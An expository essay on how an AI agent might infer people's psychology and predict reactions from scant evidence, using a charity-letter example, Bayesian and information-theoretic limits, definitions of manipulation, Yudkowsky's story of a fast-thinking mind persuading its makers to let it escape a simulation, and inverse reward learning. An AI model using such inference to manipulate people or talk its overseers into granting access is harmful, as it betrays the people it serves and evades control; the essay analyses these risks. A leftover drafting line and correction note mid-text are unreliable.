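# How an AI agent can infer human psychology and predict reactions from limited evidence

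## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. When those actions are messages to people, such as reminders, recommendations or offers in a negotiation, the agent's success depends on how people react, so predicting their reactions is useful. A human model is any representation inside an AI system that the system uses to predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Fundraisers and advertisers have long predicted reactions, mostly from records of how the same people responded before. An agent can also encounter people it has no such records on, or consider sending a message nobody has tried. What it can predict in these cases matters for safety as well as for sales. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argued that nobody could yet rule out AI systems learning to manipulate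 people without their designers intending it.

### One email and two letters

Suppose a charity that digs wells has an AI agent, which must write to a woman who has never donated. The agent has only one email from her, asking whether the wells dug five years ago still give water. It can send one of two letters. The story letter describes one family and their new well. The evidence letter reports a study that compared outcomes in villages with and without wells.

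The agent is trying to answer three separate questions. The first is what people are like in general, such as whether they give when asked and how they react to being asked twice. The second is what this woman is like. The third is how much a given letter would change what she does. A good answer to one may not answer the others. A psychologist may know a lot about charitable giving but nothing about her, and her sister may know her well and still guess wrong about the letter.

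Some notation helps to keep the question about the letter apart. Write r for her response (1 if she gives, 0 if she doesn't), m for the message, and x for the facts the agent has about her. The treatment effect of the message is

E[r | do(m), x] − E[r | do(no message), x]

E stands for the average over everyone who shares the facts x. The notation do(m) means that the agent sends the message, which is different from finding in old records that somebody received it. Charities tend to write to people they expect to give, so the people in the records who got letters would have given more than the rest anyway. To choose between two letters, the agent compares their effects, and the no-message term cancels because it is the same for both.

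Nobody can observe this effect in a single person, because if she gets the story letter, we never see what she would have done with the evidence letter or with no letter. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses the standard solution in a study of reminders to students. The students who got reminders were chosen at random, so the difference in outcomes between similar students with and without them estimates the average effect on students of that kind. The estimate is still an average over a group, however narrowly the researcher defines that group.

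### Knowing who gives without knowing which letter works

In a hypothetical mailing list of 2,000 people, half are loyal donors and half are strangers who have written in with a question.

| Chance of giving | No letter | Story letter | Evidence letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal donors | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Strangers moved by stories | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| Strangers moved by evidence | 20% | 18% | 26% |

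An agent that has only seen whether people give without a letter can learn to tell loyal donors from strangers. If it predicts that every loyal donor will give and no stranger will, it is right about 1,700 of the 2,000, or 85 percent. But it can't tell which letter to send the woman who asked about the wells, because the two kinds of stranger behave identically until they receive a letter. More records of the same sort would not separate them. Yet the choice of letter matters only for strangers, whose chance of giving it changes by eight points.

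The student experiment shows the gap between the two sorts of prediction in real data. It tested reminders on over 53,000 community-college students in New York who had to renew their financial aid applications by a deadline. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37 to 43 percent. Athey and colleagues then asked how much of that gain the college could have kept by reminding only half of the students. Reminding a random half would have kept half of the gain. Choosing the students least likely to file on their own would have kept less than a third, even though they had the most to gain. The best rule, which gave priority to students with middling chances of filing on their own, would have kept about 75 percent.

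They explain this by modeling a reminder as a small push that multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a student with a 50 percent chance of filing rises to about 57 percent, while one with a 5 percent chance rises only to about 6 percent.

However, *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that outcomes are easier to predict than effects because their signal is stronger relative to the noise. When the traits associated with giving are also associated with being swayed by a letter, a model that only predicts outcomes can pick better targets than one that tries to estimate effects directly. The student data partly support this, since choosing the students most likely to file worked rather well. This justifies using outcome prediction to decide whom to write to, but to choose between two letters to the same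 woman, the agent needs some information about the letters.

A real mailing came close to the example. The economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that promotes small loans, and J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* summarises the results. In the first round, some recent donors got an insert with a beneficiary's personal story, and others got the same insert with a final paragraph about scientific evidence that the programme worked. Overall, the evidence changed neither how many people gave nor how much. But it made people who had previously given $100 or more more likely to give, and they gave an average of $12.98 more than the comparison group, which averaged $92.17. It made smaller donors 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, compared with a base rate of 27.5 percent.

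The researchers suspect that large donors care more about impact and that analysis dampens the emotional pull on small donors. The experiment measured only gifts, so this explanation of the donors' motives remains a hypothesis. All the recipients were also recent donors, so the result may not apply to a stranger with a question about wells.

A charity can use such differences by running its own experiment. In *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising*, Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2021) used a field experiment to estimate which people would donate enough to cover the cost of sending them a gift with the donation request. Targeting those people raised substantially more, after costs, than sending the gift to everybody or to nobody.

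Learning who will respond more to an offer takes a lot of letters, though, and the agent with the email has sent none. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) reanalyzes a mailing in which Karlan and another economist, John List, offered randomly chosen donors a matching contribution. It tests whether the people with the largest predicted effects responded more than those with the smallest. When the analysis included all 6,419 of the most recent donors, a combination of four algorithms found a difference at the 10 percent level (a lenient standard) in more than three quarters of its runs.

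### How little is little

At one extreme, "limited evidence" means no data on humans at all. An agent in that position would have to reason from what is true of any creature with goals and limited time, and it couldn't tell a touching story from a dull one.

Another agent might have only traces of people's activity, such as artefacts, task descriptions and code. In the charity's case, these could be a donation form with preset amounts of $25, $50 and $100, an instruction to keep letters to one page, and a script that flags donors who have given nothing for eighteen months. The agent can infer from these that people give modest sums, that they tire of long letters, and that some stop giving, but it has no record of how anyone reacted to a letter.

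An agent may instead have plenty of data on other people but none on this person or this message. Today's language models, programs trained on vast collections of human writing to predict text, are in this position, and researchers already use them to predict reactions. Carroll and colleagues note that the training text includes novels and other writing full of manipulative behaviour. They also cite some evidence that language models infer the hidden states of the people who wrote the text, though other researchers dispute it. Some proposals for safer AI would deliberately restrict systems to one of the levels with less evidence.

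I would put the donation agent here too, if "I" were allowed.

[Correction: delete the preceding one-sentence paragraph, a drafting slip. The section continues here.]

The donation agent has data of this kind plus one email. Text about other people is better evidence of what people are like in general than of a letter's effect, because most writing records what people did and seldom what they would have done otherwise. Published experiments such as the Freedom from Hunger mailing are the exception.

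### What the email adds

Before it reads the email, the agent can assign prior probabilities to the kind of person who wrote it. Suppose 30 percent of strangers who write in are the kind moved by evidence and 70 percent the kind moved by stories. Given the numbers in the table, the story letter then has a 23.6 percent chance of bringing a gift and the evidence letter 20.4 percent, so the agent should send the story letter.

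Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possibility after the evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 40 percent of evidence-minded strangers would send an email like hers, and 10 percent of story-minded ones. The products are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability that she is evidence-minded is 0.12 out of 0.19, or about 63 percent. Her email reverses the choice, because the evidence letter now leads by 23.1 percent to 20.9.

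That result depends on the estimates of 40 and 10 percent. If 20 percent of evidence-minded strangers would write such an email, instead of 40, the posterior is 46 percent and the story letter stays ahead. The agent can use Bayes' rule to combine these figures, but for a stranger it has to get the figures themselves from what it knows about other people.

### When influence counts as manipulation

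The formula for the treatment effect doesn't include how a letter wins a donation. Suppose the agent drafts a letter to make her feel guilty, by pointing out that the charity took the trouble to answer her question and that other people who wrote in have since given, but she has not. This letter might work better than either of the other two.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise refers to exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments,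 often covertly.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sets out the main accounts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Others define it as trickery, which means getting someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Another account, which goes back to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, counts pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation.

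The guilt letter is manipulation on some of these accounts but not others. On the hidden-influence account it isn't, because she can see what it is meant to do. On the pressure account it is. On the trickery account it depends on whether guilt is appropriate, and answering an email hardly obliges her to give a charity money.

Carroll and colleagues side with the first account. They argue that a person who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. The claim about coercion is hard to accept here, because they cite a definition of coercion as leaving the target only one acceptable choice, and the woman can throw the letter away. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it, so the guilt letter could still count as manipulation.

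The evidence letter raises the opposite difficulty. Everything in it is true and it gives her a good reason to donate, so it involves no trickery or pressure. But she doesn't know that an agent inferred her character from her email and chose the letter to suit it. This may count as hidden influence, depending on what she has to be unaware of. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether that is how the system makes decisions, how it was trained, or that a system is operating at all.

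Another question is whether a machine can manipulate anyone. Pepp tentatively favours changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines. The answer depends largely on intent, which Carroll and colleagues ascribe to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. An agent that estimates the effect of every letter and sends the one it expects to work best fits that description, but a language model that writes a guilt-tripping letter because its training data contain guilt trips may not, even if the two letters are identical.

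## How much a few observations can reveal

With a simple calculation, the charity's agent learned enough from one email to change which letter it should send. A more capable agent might infer more from the same few sentences. People who worry about AI have argued about how much more since at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, published *That Alien Message*, a short story that includes an argument about this.

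### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One night the stars start to change, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Scientists record the changes as ones and zeros. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Then the stars stop changing for ten years.

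The scientists spend those years looking for a theory of the grid. To check that a theory isn't just fitted to the data, they show gifted students the first 32 rows and see whether the students' ideas predict the other 224. In one surviving theory, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives, it fits small movements of those objects, and a third lets the physicists correct their laws of motion. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

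Thousands of years later, people realise that some of the objects are aliens with tentacles, who are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The lesson is so basic that the aliens don't seem very clever. People work out how these creatures might have evolved, start guessing at their psychology, and plan how to talk them into letting humanity out of the computer simulation it seems to live in. Humans think so much faster than the aliens that the whole escape takes three alien days, including half an hour to learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to provide internet access.

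The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for the people who built it. Yudkowsky argues that human science is nowhere near the limit of what data can reveal, and that people wrongly assume the limit must be low because they hear that one exists. He thinks an AI that reasoned better and faster could therefore use a little data to learn things its makers would never expect, including how to persuade them. As an example from physics, he describes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) watching a falling apple through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

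The humans in the story, however, have far more evidence than three frames. If the grids kept coming every ten years, two thousand years of them would total about 105 megabytes. The humans also know from their own planet how evolution works, and they exchange messages with the aliens before persuading them of anything.

### Solomonoff induction

The limit Yudkowsky has in mind comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simpler explanations. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The method then discards every program whose output contradicts the observations so far. It predicts the next observation by averaging the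 remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

This works very well in theory. Suppose that a program of n bits generates the data. Each time a bit appears that the method gave less than a 50 percent chance, more than half of the remaining weight disappears. But the total can never fall below the weight of the true program, 2⁻ⁿ, so the method can make at most n such mistakes, however long the data go on. No real computer could run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

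Yudkowsky grants that even this ideal reasoner faces limits. One more bit of data "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses", or more exactly, half of the remaining probability. If the reasoner thinks the next bit has a probability p of being a one, and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, then seeing the bit removes on average

2p(1 − p)

of the probability, which is never more than a half. A very surprising bit removes more, but surprising bits are rare by definition. He also grants that a repetitive message can't convey more than a compressed version of it would, and that a bit can't convey any information about something with which it has "correlation exactly zero, across the probable worlds you imagine".

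Strictly, the last condition should require the two to be independent, not just uncorrelated. If people with very strong or very weak opinions about charity throw a letter away, and people in the middle answer it, strength of opinion may have zero correlation with answering and still predict it well.

This last limit matters more for psychology than the first. Finding the right hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones takes 30 bits if each bit rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, and about 72 if each rules out only a quarter. An inefficient reasoner can therefore make up for its inefficiency with two or three times as much data. But if the data are independent of what the reasoner wants to know, neither more of the same data nor more intelligence will help.

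### Three frames of an apple

In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a PhD in computational physics, replied with *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* titotal accepts that an AI would learn a lot from the first few frames. A single image rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two images, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is accelerating. After that the returns diminish quickly, and frame 21 contains little that wasn't in the first 20. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily help either, since with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a Game Boy's.

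Several explanations fit a video of a falling apple equally well. The Earth's mass may be attracting the apple, the ground may exert the same pull on everything, or the camera may be on a spaceship that is speeding up. Two apples falling side by side also attract each other, as all masses do in Newton's theory, but with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The attraction is too weak to see in a video, so the footage even seems to count against the theory. Cavendish measured this kind of pull between two balls, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal concludes that telling such theories apart requires isolating the variable of interest, which often takes purpose-built equipment.

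The reply also included a picture of an apple and one of some grass, with the question of how an AI might derive general relativity from them. Readers learned only afterwards that both pictures were computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity.

Some readers objected that titotal had set the bar too high, since an AI with thousands of hypotheses can consider one it finds improbable. titotal had anticipated this reading, but thought that what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned to achieve anything. Another reader pointed out that Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same fall, so the video can't favour Newton's. Their ranking then depends on which is simpler, and general relativity might be about as simple to an AI fluent in the mathematics. titotal doubted this, because Einstein was also trying to make sense of what physicists knew about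 light, which three frames of an apple don't show.

By this point both sides were arguing about the prior. If the AI would rank general relativity highly because it is simple, it could have done so before seeing the apple. So the example only weakly supports the idea that a few frames reveal a great deal, though it suggests that a good reasoner could have the right theory ready when better evidence came along.

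### From rocks to minds

As one reader noted, a hypothesis about the video must include the laws of physics and also the existence of a camera and a planet with apples on it, which take many more bits to specify than the laws do. The same is true of human psychology. Almost any object is evidence about the laws of physics, because they are the same everywhere, but most objects provide no evidence about the particular history of evolution and culture that produced human minds.

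In a 2008 comment on *That Alien Message*, a reader called Nick doubted that an AI could deduce our psychology from a video of a falling rock, because any number of alien species could have made the same video. Another commenter, Marcello, replied that the AI might learn the strength of our gravity, the density of our air, what the rock is made of, how our cameras work, which colours we see, and that we rely on sight instead of sonar. He thought all this would tell it a lot about our psychology. Nick answered that such facts would narrow the possibilities somewhat but "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies", unless evolution tends to produce similar minds everywhere.

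An example supports Nick's answer. Two species on similar planets could both see in three colours, but only one might feel guilty about not returning a favour. The charity's guilt letter would work only on that species, and the AI couldn't tell from any video of a rock which species it was dealing with.

But somebody also chose to make the video and show it to the AI. In the story, people learn more about the aliens from their choice of lesson than from the physics of the rock, because the choice depends on what the aliens think of their pupils. Even the choice is ambiguous, since clever aliens who thought humans were dim might choose the same lesson. Rival explanations like these arise whenever an observer tries to infer minds from behaviour.

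The woman's email is better evidence than the rock for the same reason. She decided to write it and chose what to ask. The agent can expect the email to be connected, perhaps weakly, to how she will react to a letter.

### Counting the bits

Information theory can measure this in bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. That means 33 yes-or-no questions are enough if each splits the remaining people in half. This is very little information, and the woman's email address is enough to identify her. But the agent can't tell from the address which letter would work on her, unless it can use the address to look up other facts about her.

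Now suppose that the agent knows one of her traits, such as how analytical she is, and that across people this trait has a correlation of 0.3 with how much they give after reading the evidence letter. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance, or spread, in gifts that the trait explains. Here it is 0.09, or 9 percent. If the trait and the gifts both follow a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear (the Gaussian case), the trait carries

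−½ log₂(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.07 bits

of information about the gift.

For example, if gifts average $50 with a standard deviation of $20, the agent should expect about $56 from a woman whose trait is one standard deviation above average. Knowing her trait reduces the agent's typical error from $20 to about $19. This predicts only her gift, which is easier than predicting how much the letter changes it.

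More traits would help, but only to a limited extent, because traits overlap. Analytical people may also tend to be well educated and to read the news, so each new fact partly repeats the others. If ten traits each had a correlation of 0.3 with the gift and 0.5 with one another, together they would explain about 16 percent of the variance in the gift. Ten unrelated traits with the same correlation with the gift would explain 90 percent. Even an unlimited number of the overlapping traits would explain only 18 percent.

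A small amount of information can still be useful. In the earlier example, the email raised the woman's estimated chance of giving in response to the evidence letter from 20.4 to 23.1 percent. That shift is only about 0.003 bits of information about whether she will give, but it changed which letter the agent should send. The better letter raises her chance of giving by about two percentage points, so if the charity wrote to a thousand strangers like her, it could expect about 21 more gifts, even though the agent would still predict that each of them won't give.

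### What more thinking can add

A cleverer agent could think about the email for much longer. It could write a personality profile of the woman, or simulate a million conversations with her. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. Let Y be her reaction, X the email, and Z anything that the agent works out from the email. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; X) is the information that X carries about Y. More thinking can extract information from the email, but it can't add any. The agent's knowledge of other people makes a big difference to how much the email reveals, but that knowledge came from other evidence, and the same limit applies once the agent has it.

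Each step of inference usually loses some information. Suppose the agent has to use the woman's email to guess how analytical she is, and its guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the trait. If the guesses are related to gifts only through the trait, they correlate with gifts at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The guess then explains about 2 percent of the variance in gifts and provides less than 0.02 bits of information about them.

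We can't tell from the theorem how close a given reasoner will get to the limit. An encrypted email contains the same information as the original, but only a reader who can break the code can get it out. So Yudkowsky could be right that people leave most of the information in their data unused, and titotal could also be right that the data often don't contain the answer. For an agent trying to predict people, the practical question is how much information human readers miss.

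Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has real limits, but that there is no particular reason to think humans are close to them. One piece of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the EU. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. This suggests that ordinary forecasters could improve. But superforecasters also did more research. One, asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, read up on how such tests work. Some of their advantage therefore came from extra evidence, and it's hard to say how much came from better use of the same evidence.

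Sotala also cites a list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters do well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and people who select job applicants do badly. Sotala attributes much of the difference to feedback, since a weather forecaster soon finds out whether it rained. If that is right, an AI with better feedback might predict people much better than experts such as clinical psychologists do. But people may also be harder to predict than the next few days' weather, in which case feedback would help less. The list doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

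An AI can't get this feedback by simulating people. It can play chess against itself because the rules are fully known, but a simulated person behaves only as the AI's model of humans predicts. Sotala points out that the AI needs outside data to check whether the model is right. Plenty of such data exist online, in forums, videos and mailing lists. The AI could read the start of a recorded conversation, predict the next reply and then check its prediction, much as chess players study published games by guessing the grandmaster's next move. This would teach it a lot about how people talk to each other. To predict reactions to a letter unlike any in the records, it would have to rely on the closest cases or test the letter on people, which has its own problems.

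### Chaos and steering

Some of a person's behaviour may be unpredictable however much evidence the agent collects. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, makes this argument starting from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend a forecast only modestly. If an error grows tenfold every day, a measurement ten times as precise extends the forecast by one day, and one a thousand times as precise extends it by three. The weather behaves somewhat like this, and after about ten days detailed forecasts are worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

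Single neurons and small networks of neurons also sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether this chaos spreads through the whole brain or dies out. Heninger and Johnson think it probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always foresee how they would respond to what it said.

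Some readers replied that an agent can steer people without predicting exactly what they will do. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long, but tries to keep it in parts of the table where it stays controllable. We deal with unpredictable weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. Human manipulators get their way without precisely predicting anyone's thoughts. Sotala similarly argues that an AI couldn't make a single plan covering every possibility, but could keep adjusting its plan as events unfold, as skilled players do in most games.

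Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't, although in some systems the statistics change unpredictably too. The charity needs to predict only the statistics. Chaos in an evidence-minded stranger's brain might help decide whether she gives on a particular day, but the agent should still send the evidence letter as long as more people like her give after it than after the story letter.

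The argument from chaos is stronger against precise, long-term control of one person. An agent that steers someone through repeated corrections has to stay in contact and see the results. One reader suggested that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to undo the influence. The charity's agent can't make corrections because it has only one email and one letter to send, while a chatbot that talks to the woman every day can see how she took each message before it writes the next.

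## Inferring goals and beliefs from choices and from what people leave behind

An agent that sees the woman do something still has to work out why, because her reason affects what she will do next. Suppose the charity answers her email with two links, one to an evaluation of its wells and one to photographs of the families who use them, and she opens the evaluation. She probably wants to know whether the wells last, but she might care more about the families and have hoped the evaluation would include interviews with them.

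People constantly guess each other's goals and beliefs from their actions, often after seeing very little. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed a mathematical model of how they do it. Planning looks for actions that would achieve a goal, so inverse planning works backwards from the actions seen to the goals and beliefs that would have led to them. Computer scientists use a closely related method called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function, a set of numbers for how good each outcome is for the person. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have used this method successfully in self-driving cars, by inferring from expert drivers what makes a good path and applying that on unfamiliar roads.

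### From an act to a goal

The observer first lists the goals the person might have and gives each a prior probability. For every goal, the observer works out how good each available action would be for someone who had it, and from that how likely such a person would be to do what this person did. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

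The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the formula leaves out the final rescaling.

The likelihood depends on how people choose. If the observer assumed that people always take the best action, a single slip would rule out their real goal for good. Researchers therefore often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a | goal) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

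Here Q(a) is the value of action a to someone with that goal, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Someone with a β of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very high β almost always takes the best option.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to want facts about the wells or a sense of closeness to the families. If she wants facts, the evaluation is worth 2 to her and the photographs are worth 0. If she wants closeness, the values are reversed. With β = 1, someone who wants facts opens the evaluation with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone who wants closeness opens it with probability 0.12. After seeing her open the evaluation, the agent should be 88 percent sure that she wants facts. With β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent should be only 55 percent sure. The difference comes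 entirely from β, which is how rational the agent assumes she is.

An agent that overestimates β can become very confident on weak evidence. If her real β is 0.1 but the agent assumes it is 1, and she picks the factual link in six of ten similar pairs, the agent will be 98 percent sure that she wants facts when it should be about 60 percent sure. If she actually wanted closeness, she would still pick the factual link at least six times in about a quarter of such sets of ten, and the agent would then be at least 98 percent sure of the wrong goal.

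Watching more choices would correct some of this, since someone who splits six to four is not very consistent. But β and Q appear in the formula only as a product, so a woman who cares twice as much about facts and chooses half as reliably will behave exactly the same way.

To predict what she will do next, the agent averages the probability of each action across her possible goals, weighting each goal by its posterior probability. After one click, with β = 1, it should expect her to choose the factual link again with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79 percent. With β = 0.1, the probability is barely above 50 percent.

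### Aliens in a maze

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and his co-authors showed participants animations of a dot moving through a maze. They said the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. At some point the animation paused and participants rated how likely each destination was.

Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they thought B was less likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the shortcut. An observer can therefore learn a lot from the options someone passes up.

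The best model in this experiment assumed that the dot's goal could change along the way. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings of 16 participants, but a crude rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96. The rule went wrong mostly when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't.

In a later experiment, 23 people predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly made the same detour from different places, participants inferred that it wanted to stop there on the way and expected it to do so again. A model that included such stops had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers. The models based on a changing goal and on the last move had correlations of only 0.54, and a model with a single fixed destination did no better than chance. The accuracy of an inference therefore depends heavily on which goals the observer considers.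 The charity's agent would make a similar mistake if it considered only "wants facts" and "wants closeness" and the woman was a journalist checking a story.

These correlations show that the models agree with human observers, but they can't show that the observers were right, because the dots had no goals.

Baker and colleagues also assumed that the dot could see the whole maze. In real life, someone may walk around a wall because she doesn't know about the gap. An observer who allows for this has to infer beliefs and goals together, and different combinations can explain the same action. The dot may be heading for A, or it may be heading for B by what it thinks is the only route. Likewise, if the woman had ignored the evaluation, it might have been because she didn't care whether wells last or because she thought she would have to pay to read it. To tell which explanation is right, the agent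 needs to know what she has seen or observe a choice that the belief wouldn't affect.

Beliefs also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect people treat a person's behaviour as fixed. It studies people who are still learning, without assuming that they choose nearly optimally. A new donor who reads about charities may start to choose differently even though her goals haven't changed, and an agent that averages her early and late choices would misread both.

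### What an intact vase reveals

An agent can sometimes infer what people want without seeing them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman, Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

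Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on one trip in ten, and someone who cares would never break it. If Alice is equally likely at first to be either kind of person, an intact vase after one trip makes it 53 percent likely that she cares. After thirty trips, that rises to 96 percent, because a careless person would have had only a 4 percent chance of leaving the vase whole. The carpet is much less informative, since it looks the same whether or not Alice likes walking on it.

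Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for many features of a room at once. It starts with a guess at Alice's reward, in the form of weights on features such as the number of broken vases. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, it calculates how someone with that reward would have behaved. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as the robot finds it:

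P(room now | reward) = Σ P(history | reward)

Next it adjusts the weights to make this probability larger, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. To compute each adjustment, it averages over the histories that could have led to the room, counting more likely ones more heavily. Listing every history would take far too long, so the program works forward one moment at a time and reuses its earlier results. Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for the task Alice gave it.

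Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms and compared it with simpler approaches. A robot that only followed its instructions walked through the vase and broke it. A robot that avoided all changes to the room spared the vase, but when the researchers added a moving toy train, the robot immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing. The new algorithm avoided both mistakes. It left the train alone because the train's position was not evidence of what Alice wanted.

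The robot could also infer tasks. In one room, it had no instructions but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It concluded that Alice wanted apples in the basket and started picking them. In another, one of two batteries was missing and the toy train was still running, so the robot put the second battery in the train when it was needed. It had also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since she had used one up. The robot couldn't tell from the evidence whether she disliked batteries or liked working trains, but here both inferences led it to do the right thing.

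The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. A careless person would also have left that vase intact, so the robot learned nothing from it and broke it. The robot did better when the researchers didn't tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered trips on which she would have had to avoid the vase. It inferred, partly from trips she had never made, that she cared about the vase.

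The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain the one or two things she did. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what not to break, but it may miss what she wants done. For example, if it thinks she took a hundred steps to collect two apples, it will infer that she doesn't want apples very much.

The experiments simplified the robot's task by giving it a complete account of how the room changes and a list of the features that might matter. Without that account, it would be hard to tell which parts of the room were due to Alice. The algorithm also wouldn't infer that people want something if no one's choices brought it about. For example, we want oxygen in the air, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because we didn't put it there.

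The charity's agent could reason similarly about the instruction to keep letters to one page. If the staff have been free to change it for twenty years and haven't, it probably serves some purpose. But that purpose could be to please readers or to save on printing, and if the limit came from a software template, it may have no purpose at all. The files mainly reflect the staff's preferences, and are evidence about donors only as far as the staff learned from donors' reactions. Even so, tasks set by people tend to contain such clues, so it is hard to withhold all information about people from an agent that does these tasks.

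### Telling what people want from how they err

So far the agent has had to assume something about how people choose. It can't replace that assumption by observing behaviour alone, because *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour isn't enough to separate what people want from how they err. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases.

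Suppose that the woman always gives after an evidence letter and always ignores a story letter. At least three descriptions fit this perfectly.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | +1 for giving after an evidence letter or ignoring a story letter, 0 for anything else | Gives after evidence letters, ignores story letters |
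| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for giving after an evidence letter or ignoring a story letter, 0 for anything else | Gives after evidence letters, ignores story letters |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Gives after evidence letters, ignores story letters |

On the first description, she is perfectly rational and gets what she wants; on the second, she is perfectly anti-rational and always does what she likes least; and on the third, she doesn't want anything. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces what she does.

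Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. For example, an observer can't tell whether all of someone's rewards have been doubled, but doubling them doesn't change which options that person prefers. Some other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen a rational person act in enough different environments. Seeing more environments wouldn't show whether the woman is rational, though, because she could be anti-rational in all of them.

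An assistant that tries to give her what she wants could fail badly. Armstrong and Mindermann build on an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable outcome and the one the assistant brings about. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

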